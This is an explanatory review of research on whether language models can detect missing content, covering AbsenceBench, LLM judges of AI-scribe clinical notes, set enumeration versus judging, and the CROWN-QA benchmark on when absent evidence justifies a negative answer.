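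Part of the effect may just come from how F1 is calculated, though. Suppose a model lists 80% of the missing lines in a 200-line poem and wrongly lists 5% of the lines that are still there. Its F1 is 71% if a tenth of the poem is missing and 86% if half is missing, even though its error rates are the same in both cases. The score is lower when fewer lines are missing because false reports make up a larger share of the list.

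Models found inserted text far more easily than missing text. Fu and colleagues added lines about Harry Potter characters to the poems and code changes, at the same rate as they had earlier removed lines, and asked three models to list the additions. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-4-Maverick all scored about 99.5% on the poems and between 86% and 97% on the code. Across both kinds of text, they averaged about 96% for added lines and about 39% for missing lines, a difference of 56.9 percentage points.

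This comparison is less fair than it looks because the models could find the added lines without looking at the original. A line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem, and the prompt told the models that the extra lines would be about Harry Potter. Missing lines have no topic to search for, so the models could find them only by comparing the two versions. Adding lines from another part of the same poet's work would have been a much better comparison.

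### Why a gap might be hard for attention

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the way language models read. Nearly all of them are transformers, a kind of neural network that represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. An attention head is a part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, gives the standard version. The head first uses learned weights to turn each token's vector into three new ones: a query, which represents what would be relevant to this token; a key, which queries can match; and a value, which holds the content to pass on. For a token i and every token j up to and including it, the head then computes:

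Score: s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Weight: a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, m)), summing over every token m up to i

Output: y(i) = Σ a(i, j) × v(j), summing over every token j up to i

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The score is high when the query of token i matches the key of token j. The second step turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

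Every token in the text has a key that a query can match. On this hypothesis, models find inserted lines easily because attention can go straight to their tokens, and miss removed lines because those lines leave no tokens in the copy and therefore no keys to match.

The removed line still has keys in the original, however. The hard part is establishing that the copy has no matching line, and the formula suggests why. Suppose a head checks one line of the original against three lines of the copy, scoring the matching line 5 and the other two −2 each. (For simplicity, each line counts as one token.) The matching line gets 99.8% of the weight. If someone deletes it, the other two get 50% each, although neither matches, because the weights still have to add up to 1. The output is now an average of two irrelevant lines.

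According to Wang, trained models handle this by putting unwanted weight on a fixed position, usually the first token, whose value they learn to make small. OpenAI's gpt-oss model has a more direct solution, a "phantom" key that belongs to no token and has a value of zero. If the phantom's score is 0 in the example above, it gets less than 1% of the weight when the matching line is present and 79% when it is absent, and the output shrinks accordingly. In principle, later parts of the network could use that drop to detect that nothing matched. Wang measured how well models with a phantom key predicted ordinary text, so it is unclear whether the key would help them find missing lines.

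### What the placeholders show

To test their hypothesis, Fu and colleagues put a visible marker at each gap, either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. This gave attention something to match, and scores rose by an average of 35.7%, or about 16 percentage points. The worded marker worked better:

| Model | No marker | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
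| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The hypothesis predicts this improvement, but so does almost any other explanation, because the markers show where text is missing. The model only has to find each marker and copy the line that belongs there. It can also count the markers to learn how many gaps there are, which should reduce false reports. A better test would put the same marker in many places where nothing is missing. If scores still rose, it couldn't be because the markers revealed the gaps.

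Even with every gap marked, GPT-4.1-mini scored only 50.4% on poems, compared with 99.5% on the inserted Harry Potter lines. If the only problem were that a gap gives the model nothing to attend to, marking the gaps should have brought its score much closer to 99.5%. It evidently had trouble with the remaining task of finding the right place in the original and copying out the missing line.

Lining up two long, nearly identical texts may be difficult in itself. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) trained small transformers to copy strings of two symbols and examined their attention. In the final layer, attention went to the correct position but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby, apparently because similar patterns surrounded them. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026), which reuses the AbsenceBench task to study the effect of breaking up words, also describes the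 task as needing exact alignment between the two texts. An alignment problem would explain both the low scores for missing lines and the high scores for Harry Potter, and markers would reduce it by showing where to look. The 2025 experiments can't distinguish this explanation from the one about missing keys, and both may be partly right.

Whatever the reason for the improvement, markers are not a practical remedy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions in clinical notes, points out that anyone who knew where to put a marker would already have found the gap.

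### Attention features that encode absence

Attention can represent absence in at least some cases, which rules out a stronger version of the hypothesis. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) looks for simple rules that describe the output of attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It first breaks down each head's output into "features", recurring patterns that are active for some texts and inactive for others. Many features follow a rule about two tokens. For example, one becomes active at the word "then" if "If" came earlier.

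Other features depend on a token *not* being there. One becomes active near the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" appears earlier in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and makes the feature less active, because attention weights have to add up to 1. A high activation therefore implicitly encodes both that the text contains a web address and that it doesn't contain "twitter".

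Friedman and colleagues checked the effect by adding one to four copies of such a distracting word to the start of real texts. The more copies they added, the less active the features became. They call these patterns absence rules, and their estimates of the share of features that have one range from over a quarter to a majority.

Finding a missing line of verse is a very different task. The web-address feature responds to the absence of one particular word, a pattern the model learned in training, whereas AbsenceBench can remove any line from a poem the model may never have seen. The same study also found a kind of feature that becomes more active as a word occurs more often, which seems closer to what AbsenceBench requires. In that benchmark, a line that was kept usually appears twice in the prompt, once in each version of the poem, while a removed line appears only once. A model that could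 count whole lines in this way could find the missing ones without attending to the gaps.

### Scores since 2025

The 2025 scores in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* are now out of date, although they still fill the top places on the project's leaderboard. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) report far better results for Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025. They were studying whether AI agents could rebuild published tests from a description. The agents wrote a program that loaded the items, sent them to Claude and marked its answers. The program did not compare the texts for Claude, which answered all 3,278 items twice, once with the original prompts and once with more generic ones.

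| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | Claude 4 Sonnet, original prompts | Claude 4 Sonnet, generic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 72.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Numbers | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Code changes | 40.0 | 44.7 | 23.4 |

The rise is only partly due to a better model. In the first full run, Claude 4 Sonnet often stopped following the instructions on long items, and its F1 for all items together was 71% with the original prompts. Benjelloun and colleagues then ran the items in batches of 80, checked that each batch had the right number of answers in the right order, and repeated batches where necessary. The same model then scored 96%. The 2025 models might also have done better with this kind of help, so their scores probably understate their ability.

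The 96% also overstates Claude's performance, because the long poems contain most of the missing lines and so dominate the total. Claude listed exactly what had been removed for 63% of items. Since it got the number sequences right, its lists were fully correct for only about 42% of the poems and code changes.

No AbsenceBench scores for models from late 2026 seem to be public. A model from May 2025 already scored close to 100% on poems and numbers, so newer ones probably do well on those two parts. Their performance on code changes is harder to guess.

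### Why code changes stay hard

With the original prompts, Claude 4 Sonnet found nearly all the lines missing from the code changes (99.9% recall), but its precision was only 28.8%. On average, a code change had 3.8 missing lines and Claude listed 13.1, so more than nine of the lines it listed were still in the copy. With the generic prompts, it listed 26.1 lines and its precision fell to 13.4%.

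Benjelloun and colleagues attribute the difference between the two runs to the wording of the prompts. The original prompt instructs the model to consider only added and deleted lines and ignore the unchanged lines around them, while the generic prompt is a broader request for whatever is missing. The wording doesn't explain why the original prompt still produced so many false reports. Repetition may be one cause, because code has many short lines, such as a single closing bracket, that recur often and are hard to match between two versions.

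The scoring may have added to the problem in 2025. Fu and colleagues checked whether each line was present in the model's response. If their program looked for the line anywhere in the response, a correct answer containing a closing bracket would also count as listing every line that consists of just that bracket. This would limit the scores of good and bad models alike, which might be why the scores were so close together. It can't fully explain the low scores, since marking the gaps raised Claude-3.7-Sonnet's score on code from 35.7% to 64.9%.

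When a programmer uses Claude 4 Sonnet to check that an edit hasn't lost anything, most of the lines it reports as missing are false alarms, which take time to dismiss. But a line it doesn't report is almost certainly still there, because the model catches nearly every line that is missing.

### Leaving the comparison to a program

Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve all their tasks in time proportional to the length of the text. It would count how often each line occurs in the copy, then go through the original line by line. If the line's count was above zero, the program would subtract one. Otherwise it would report the line as missing. In the poem about weedy rhymes, the first and third lines each have a match, so the program would report only the second. For a code change, it would also skip any line that the programmer hadn't added or deleted.

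An agent that can run code could write this program in seconds and should get almost everything right, including the code changes. For exact copies, this is a better method than asking a model to read both versions, because the program's accuracy does not drop when the text is long or lines repeat. A high score from such an agent would be evidence that it can choose and write the right program, but would provide little evidence about whether the underlying model can notice a gap by reading.

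The program works only if the surviving lines are identical in both versions. If an editor has reworded a sentence, the program reports the old wording as missing even though the meaning remains. If the shorter text is a summary, it reports almost every line. Judging whether a summary has lost something important requires a reader who understands both texts. Fu and colleagues therefore warn that even a model that solved AbsenceBench might overlook a missing step in an argument or a missing piece of evidence, particularly when it has no original to compare against.

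## Reviewing a document for omissions with no complete copy to compare

Most documents have no complete original to compare them with. Someone reviewing a doctor's note of a consultation, for example, has to work out what the note should contain and then check that each item is there. Reviewers can disagree about what belongs, such as whether the note should say that the patient lives alone. AbsenceBench avoided this problem by counting every removed line as missing.

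This problem arises in practice with ambient AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the clinician to check and sign. The usual automated check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026, tests whether such judges can find omissions. The four researchers behind it work at Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools. They recommend a method they designed, and their lead author is the physician who checked many of the results. They have released their data, prompts and judgments so others can repeat the work.

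### How often scribes leave things out

A companion census, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. A model went through the notes 12 times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 as important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these. 618 errors survived, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one. Omissions made up 23.1% of the surviving errors, and 15.4% of the notes had at least one omission.

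Human reviewers in earlier audits found a very different mix, with omissions making up 54% to 86% of all errors. Some of this gap probably comes from the standard reviewers apply. Given the same evidence, the same model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of possible errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

The 15.4% is probably too low, because suspected errors had to survive refutation by LLM judges. The judges let through 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. The lead author, who didn't know the judges' decisions, reviewed a sample and upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors, but also thought all nine rejected ones were genuine. An independent clinician upheld all 12 surviving errors she saw.

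### Building notes with one known gap

To measure how many omissions a judge finds, researchers need notes in which they know exactly what is missing. Clinicians' notes in public collections of consultations turned out to be unreliable. The Composo team had a model compare 98 of them with their transcripts, and the model found at least one important discrepancy in every note. The average was about 11 per note in a British collection and seven in an American one.

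The team therefore worked from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts that a correct note should contain, with a quotation from the transcript to support each one. Other model calls checked the list for unsupported, trivial or leaked items.
2. A model used the list to correct the clinician's note, which produced a "clean" note.
3. A model made a flawed twin of the clean note by removing one fact, adding a false one or altering a true one.

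The team tested the listing step on consultations they had written themselves, for which they already had lists of facts. In the 27 consultations that passed their checks, the model recovered 646 of 650 facts.

Removing a fact was hard because clinical notes repeat information. In the clean notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the team tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by models from different families. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

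The benchmark has 500 pairs, of which 298 contain an omission and 202 an addition or alteration. The main tests use 495 of these pairs but only 112 clean notes, because several flawed notes can share the same clean version. Of the 293 omissions tested, 150 leave no trace of the missing fact, 86 leave a fragment of it and 57 leave a full restatement elsewhere. The team also graded each missing fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. A fact is critical if getting it wrong could plausibly change treatment or create a safety risk.

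This measures whether a judge can find facts that somebody removed, which is not quite the same as finding documentation failures. No independent clinician has confirmed that a doctor would consider these notes deficient, and the team calls this the study's main unresolved question.

### Eight judges on the same notes

The team scored each judge by how well it told a flawed note from its clean twin:

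Paired score = P(flawed note rated lower) + ½ × P(tie)

The best judge rated the note with the omission lower in 43% of the omission pairs, the same in 41%, and higher in 16%. Its score was about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

This score measures how well a judge could do with a complete copy of the note for comparison, which nobody has in practice. The team therefore also measured how often each judge flagged a note on its own, with and without an omission.

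The eight judges used the same GPT-family model but differed in three ways. The team told some judges to check only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, and told others to check for important omissions too. Some judges answered yes or no, while others gave a score from 0 to 10. The team asked some judges once and others eight times. None could write out reasoning before answering.

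| Told to check | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, additions and alterations | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
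| Support and omissions | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and omissions | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and omissions | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and omissions | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The lowest omission scores are unsurprising because those judges had not been asked to look for omissions. The four judges that had been asked are a fairer comparison, and they still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

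None of the eight judges would be much use for checking a single note. The yes/no judges that looked for omissions flagged about 41% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes. The scoring judges flagged very few notes of either kind, and changing their cut-off did not help.

The team also gave two of the eight prompts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better. With the prompt that asked for a single score covering omissions, it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of clean ones. Like the first model, it still did much worse on omissions than on other errors (paired scores of 0.68 and 0.96). The failure on single notes may be specific to the first model, but Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off completely, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the model or from a little extra reasoning.

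The team explains the imbalance with AbsenceBench's hypothesis that a gap gives a model's attention nothing to focus on. A simpler explanation may be enough, which is that a judge needs to know what a complete note would contain to recognise an omission, but not to see that a dose in the note contradicts the transcript.

### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

The table shows three possible remedies: asking about omissions, using a score, and asking eight times. Each raised the paired score for omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average. Together they raised it from 0.50 to 0.63, but did not make any judge usable on single notes.

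The team also reworded the prompt of a judge from Composo's own product. The original prompt stated that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement lowered the share of notes with omissions that the judge flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an explicit instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes under each of the three wordings, so the added instruction helped, but the false-alarm rate was still above 10%, the most the team thought a hospital could tolerate.

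The team then tried GEPA, a program that tests a prompt on examples and has a model rewrite it based on a description of its mistakes. They used it on the best of the eight judges, but the winning prompt scored only 0.004 higher on new consultations. They also used it on a prompt for checking individual facts. The winning prompt scored 0.052 higher than the original on the 20 consultations GEPA had used to choose it, but 0.023 lower on 47 new ones.

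These searches were handicapped because GEPA tested every prompt with reasoning turned off and a short limit on the answer. An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check the note for each one, but the judge had no room to do this. When the team later ran that prompt with reasoning turned on, it was one of their two best methods.

### Turning an omission into a presence check

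Asking whether anything is missing gives a judge nothing specific to look for. Asking whether the note records the patient's clindamycin allergy does, and the judge can answer by searching for it. The Composo team built a pipeline that turns the general question into many specific ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
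2. Another call drops duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge decides whether each remaining fact is in the note, and a further check looks again at any that seem absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The alternative is the prompt from GEPA, with which a model does the listing and checking in a single call and then gives a score out of 10. Any score below 10 counts as a flag. The figures below for this prompt use a majority vote over three runs.

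| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

Both methods are far better than the original eight judges but still miss most omissions. The single call costs about a tenth as much per note, although someone who gets a score of 9 has to reread the whole note to find out why.

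The pipeline's last step matters because averaging its verdicts would lose most of the information. The average share of facts present was 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission, since one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. On a smaller set of notes not used for prompt optimisation, averaging caught 7.6% of omissions at a 2.1% false-alarm rate, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% at the same rate.

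The team tried to separate the effects of having a list and judging each fact separately. On the held-back notes, an ordinary judge had a paired score of 0.57 for omissions, which rose to 0.63 when it was given the pipeline's list. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, scored 0.79. The list therefore seems to account for about a quarter of the improvement.

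It is less clear that listing explains the single call's success. With reasoning turned on, an ordinary prompt scored 0.67, the same as the prompt that asks for a list. The list prompt gives nearly all clean notes a score of exactly 10, which makes the cut-off easy to set, but the team did not test whether the ordinary prompt would do the same when allowed to reason. The best evidence for checking facts one by one therefore comes from the pipeline.

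One objection is that the pipeline works much like the process that built the benchmark, so it might do well by listing the same facts. The team responds with a cruder method that also checks facts one by one but uses separate prompts and a different model to list them. It scored 0.80 on the same notes, which is good evidence that the pipeline's result doesn't depend on its particular prompts. The lead author also reviewed a sample of ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which system had given which verdict. He sided with the pipeline on all ten, though the sample is too small to settle much.

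The pipeline still misses three-quarters of omissions, mainly because it is hard to decide which facts a note needs. If it also flagged notes that lacked a supporting fact, it would catch 59.0% of omissions, but its false alarm rate would rise to 35.7% because good notes often leave such facts out. Even the critical grade is debatable. The lead author reviewed ten facts that had triggered flags and thought all ten mattered clinically, but he considered only one critical at first and six after looking at more context.

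Real notes are harder than these constructed ones. The team ran both methods on 87 notes from the census with a confirmed omission and 174 in which the census had found no errors. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions that the census missed. After the team lowered the cut-off, the single call caught 32.2% of the omission notes with 5.2% false alarms, compared with 29.9% and 9.8% for the best ordinary judge, a much smaller advantage than on the constructed notes. The pipeline's flags were still informative. In 34 of the 45 omission notes it flagged, it named the same missing fact as the census.

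The pipeline also does badly on additions and alterations because an invented fact does not remove any real fact. Its paired score is 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single call. Anyone using the pipeline would need a separate judge for false statements.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Suppose a patient tells the doctor about a penicillin allergy. The note leaves it out of the allergy section but mentions it in the treatment plan as the reason to avoid amoxicillin. A judge asked whether the note records the allergy will correctly answer yes and miss the gap in the allergy section.

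This is why both methods fail when the missing fact is restated elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single call flagged four (7.0%), which is about how often it flags clean notes. Among the remaining omissions, the pipeline caught 30.5% and the single call caught 44.1%.

Whether such notes are deficient is debatable. Someone who reads the whole note will still find the fact, but across the benchmark, 55 of 61 surviving restatements were under a different heading from the statement that the team removed. A doctor who reads just the allergy section before prescribing would miss an allergy recorded only elsewhere in the note.

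The team suggests having the judge check each section separately, for example by checking whether the allergy section records the allergy. They have not tested this. The judge would also need to know which section each fact belongs in, and some facts reasonably belong in several.

### Judging a set and listing it

Checking facts one by one can reveal an omission only if the missing fact is on the checklist. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models are much worse at producing complete lists than at judging one item at a time.

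In their simplest test, a model sees 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either lists all the words that fit or answers yes or no for each word in turn. A program can work out the right answers, so nobody has to rely on a model's opinion. The scores are F1:

| Model | Judging each word | Listing the words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.48 |
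| GPT-5.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The models understood the rules. When Chen and colleagues asked three of the Qwen models to write a short program that applied the rule, the programs scored between 0.98 and 1.00. The models had difficulty producing the whole list in one pass and stopping at the right point. Some of this difficulty came from copying errors, especially in the smallest model, where 42% of the words it listed were not among the 15. But a format in which the models didn't have to choose which words to copy or when to stop only narrowed the gap.

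Reasoning nearly eliminated the gap, presumably because it lets a model go through the words one at a time. This works when a short rule defines the set. Reasoning worked less well when Chen and colleagues asked models to write tests for computer programs, which amounts to defining the set of correct programs. With reasoning, the F1 of Claude's tests rose from 0.65 to 0.86, still below the 0.96 Claude scored when judging programs directly. GPT-5.1's tests did not improve.

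No short rule defines what a clinical note must contain either, so it makes sense that reasoning helped the ordinary judge of clinical notes but didn't solve the problem. However, listing facts from a transcript seems easier than the word test might suggest. The model that built the clinical benchmark recovered almost every fact on the human lists, but it was weaker at deciding which facts mattered. It listed 42 facts per consultation, compared with 24 on the human lists.

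### Planted extras and planted omissions

Chen and colleagues also tested how well models review other people's lists. They took groups of synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words, then added two wrong words to some, removed two right ones from others, and left the rest unchanged. They asked a model to correct each list.

| Reviewer | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions restored | Unsupported words added per correct list |
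|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught extras six to seven times as often as omissions. The largest model caught extras only 2.3 times as often, but it also suggested far more words for lists that were already complete. Some of those suggestions may have been right, because WordNet leaves out some synonyms.

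The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1 and the 15-word lists, where the right answers are exact. The model caught 94.3% of the extras and restored 63.6% of the omissions, but it also removed words from 64.0% of correct lists and added words to 54.4% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, it did about 30 percentage points better than indiscriminate editing on extras and 9 points better on omissions, and the 9-point advantage could be due to chance. The ratio of six to seven therefore does not apply to models in general, although every reviewer in these tests found extras more easily than omissions.

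Repeated review could make a list less complete each time if it mostly removes items. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that writes school test questions and reviews its own answer keys. The errors in its keys included 316 missing answers and 33 incorrect extra answers. This evidence is weak because an automated grader classified the errors, and when it regraded the same free-answer questions, it repeated only a quarter of its fail verdicts.

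### Why a reviewer can't be certain that a list is complete

Chen and colleagues argue that some of this imbalance would remain even for a reviewer with perfect judgment. Let V be everything that might belong on a list, S the items that do belong, and L the list under review. The reviewer can name any item and learn for certain whether it is in S, but they don't know how many items S contains and can't ask about every item outside L.

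The reviewer can easily find the extras if there are enough questions to ask about every item on L, because each "no" identifies an extra.

Omissions are different because the reviewer will run out of questions before naming every item outside L. Suppose all the answers so far are consistent with L being complete, and let z be an item the reviewer hasn't named. The answers would have been the same if z also belonged on the list, so the reviewer can't tell whether L is complete or lacks z without thinking of z.

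Without a complete copy, a reviewer can't be certain that nothing is missing, but a failed search is still evidence. Suppose a list has 10 of 100 possible items, and there is a 50% chance that it is complete and a 50% chance that exactly one of the other 90 is missing. If one is missing, a reviewer who checks 60 of the 90 at random would find it two-thirds of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that something is missing falls from 50% to 25%.

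A reviewer can sometimes notice an omission without a complete copy. The reviewer may happen to think of the missing item, or may know how many items to expect. For example, a reviewer who knows that a patient takes six medicines can tell that a list of five is incomplete, even without knowing which medicine is missing.

The argument applies equally to people, language models and ordinary programs, so it can't explain why models do worse than people. It doesn't apply when the reviewer can name every item that might be missing. GPT-5.1 could see all 15 words when it reviewed the word lists, so its trouble with omissions there came from failing to check them. A reviewer of clinical notes who has the transcript can likewise find the facts to check there. A reviewer who has only the note must think of the missing facts unaided, so the argument applies in full.

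### How physicians compare

Physicians may not share the imbalance. Joshua Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians saw 18 messages with drafts, four of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before sending it. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, and that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

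*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compares the types of error in that experiment. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, whereas the LLM judges were good at finding factual errors but poor at finding omissions.

With only four faulty drafts and 20 physicians, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two types of error. Replying to patients is also a different task from checking a note against a transcript, and the Composo team did not test people on its own notes. The similar rates are a reason to doubt that omissions are always harder to find, but they don't show that a physician would find more of them than a good automated method. In another study, clinicians who could consult the source document found 50.4% of omissions.

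No published study seems to have measured how often people overlook a fact that remains only under another heading. If they often do, changing the layout of clinical notes might help more than building a better judge.

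## Deciding whether a record is complete enough to support a no

Someone reviewing a clinical note can often tell easily that an item is missing, because the question names the item and the list doesn't include it. It is harder to decide whether the list would have included the item if it applied to the patient. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make this judgment, using a benchmark called CROWN-QA.

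One of their questions is whether any paper at MLConf 2024, an invented conference, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The titles are always the same, but their source changes:

| Source of the titles | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search across all tracks | Unknown |
| Official index of every title at the conference | No |
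| Official index of the main track | Unknown |

The search may have left out a matching paper. The main-track index is complete, but a matching paper could have been in another track.

### The rule for a justified "no"

A source can be complete for one question and not for another. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope that the evidence claims to describe. If nothing in the evidence supports a "yes", Min and colleagues count "no" as correct only when both of these hold:

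1. The evidence is complete for S(E).
2. S(q) ⊆ S(E), which means that everything the question asks about falls within the scope of the evidence.

Otherwise the correct answer is "unknown". An index of every MLConf paper since 2020 would justify a "no" about 2024, because its scope is wider than the question's. The search results fail the first condition, and the main-track index fails the second. The rule assumes that the source's description is accurate, so "no" is still the correct label even if the official index contains a mistake.

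The benchmark measures over-closure and under-closure separately:

Over-closure rate = P(model answers "no" | correct answer is "unknown")

Under-closure rate = P(model answers "unknown" | correct answer is "no")

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example of over-closure from outside this kind of benchmark. A user asked how much Green Fields Co. had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The system found documents about 2018 that did not mention fundraising, and answered that the company had raised nothing that month.

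Min and colleagues also score answers in pairs. Each pair has two versions of a question, one where "no" is correct and one where "unknown" is correct, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always answers "no" gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs. One that guesses at random between the two answers gets about a quarter of the pairs right.

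### How the pairs differ

The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 pairs about student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules, and proceedings and catalogues. The two versions in a pair have the same question and listed facts, and differ only in how they describe the source. In one version, the source covers the question completely. In the other, the source is partial in half of the pairs, and in the rest it is complete for the wrong scope, such as a different population or only part of the period in question. The researchers rejected mismatches that a model could spot only by noticing a different name or year.

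They also varied how the text conveys coverage:

| Type | How the text conveys coverage |
|---|---|
| Explicit | "This is the complete list" |
| Paraphrased | "The official registry of all" items of some kind |
| Implied | The kind of source, such as a "master index" or a "highlights digest" |
| Misleading | A prominent mention of a complete source, which does not establish that the list shown covers the question |

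For the implied type, the complete sources are a system of record, a master index, a canonical register and a definitive index. The partial ones are an activity feed, an update bulletin, a highlights digest and a briefing summary. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so the model has to infer from the name that a source such as a highlights digest leaves things out.

### Results for three small models

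Min and colleagues tested three models that are small by 2026 standards: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Using a plain prompt, they asked whether the absence justified a negative answer, without explaining the rule. Over-closure was 37.2% for Qwen, 40.8% for Haiku and 76.0% for Gemma, each higher than the model's under-closure. Gemma got both answers right in only 23.2% of pairs, slightly worse than tossing a coin for each answer, because it usually answered "no" to both versions.

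The models handled partial sources much worse than mismatched scopes. With the plain prompt, Qwen answered "no" to both versions in 56.6% of the pairs with a partial source and 14.6% of those with a scope mismatch. The figures were 67.9% and 13.3% for Haiku, and 97.9% and 53.9% for Gemma. A likely reason is that a model can find a scope mismatch by comparing the question with the description of the source, but may need outside knowledge to recognise that a source is partial.

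The results for the four types of wording support this explanation. When the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models did very well on pairs with explicit or paraphrased coverage, and very badly when coverage was only implied:

| Both versions right, complete–partial pairs | Explicit | Paraphrased | Implied | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.9% | 97.1% | 8.7% | 33.3% |
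| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 15.1% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 6.4% | 61.5% |

These models can apply the rule when the text states how complete the source is, but they mostly fail when they have to infer completeness from the kind of source. Across the four prompts in the paper's main table, they correctly answered "no" for at least 82.4% of the sources implied to be complete, but correctly answered "unknown" for at most 27.9% of those implied to be partial.

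The labels may explain some of the errors. An activity feed could record everything that happens, and the researchers set the labels by design, checked only a sample by hand and report no scores for people. But a "highlights digest" is hard to read as a complete list, and under the same four prompts no model answered "unknown" for more than 31.6% of the digests.

### Prompts that move the errors

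The researchers tried six other prompts. Four stated the rule, either alone or with an extra instruction: to reason step by step, to answer "unknown" when in doubt, or to review a first answer in a second call. The other two asked for a structured answer, in which the model describes the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence before judging whether one covers the other. Each cell shows over-closure, then under-closure:

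| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule and reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule and caution | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule and self-check | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
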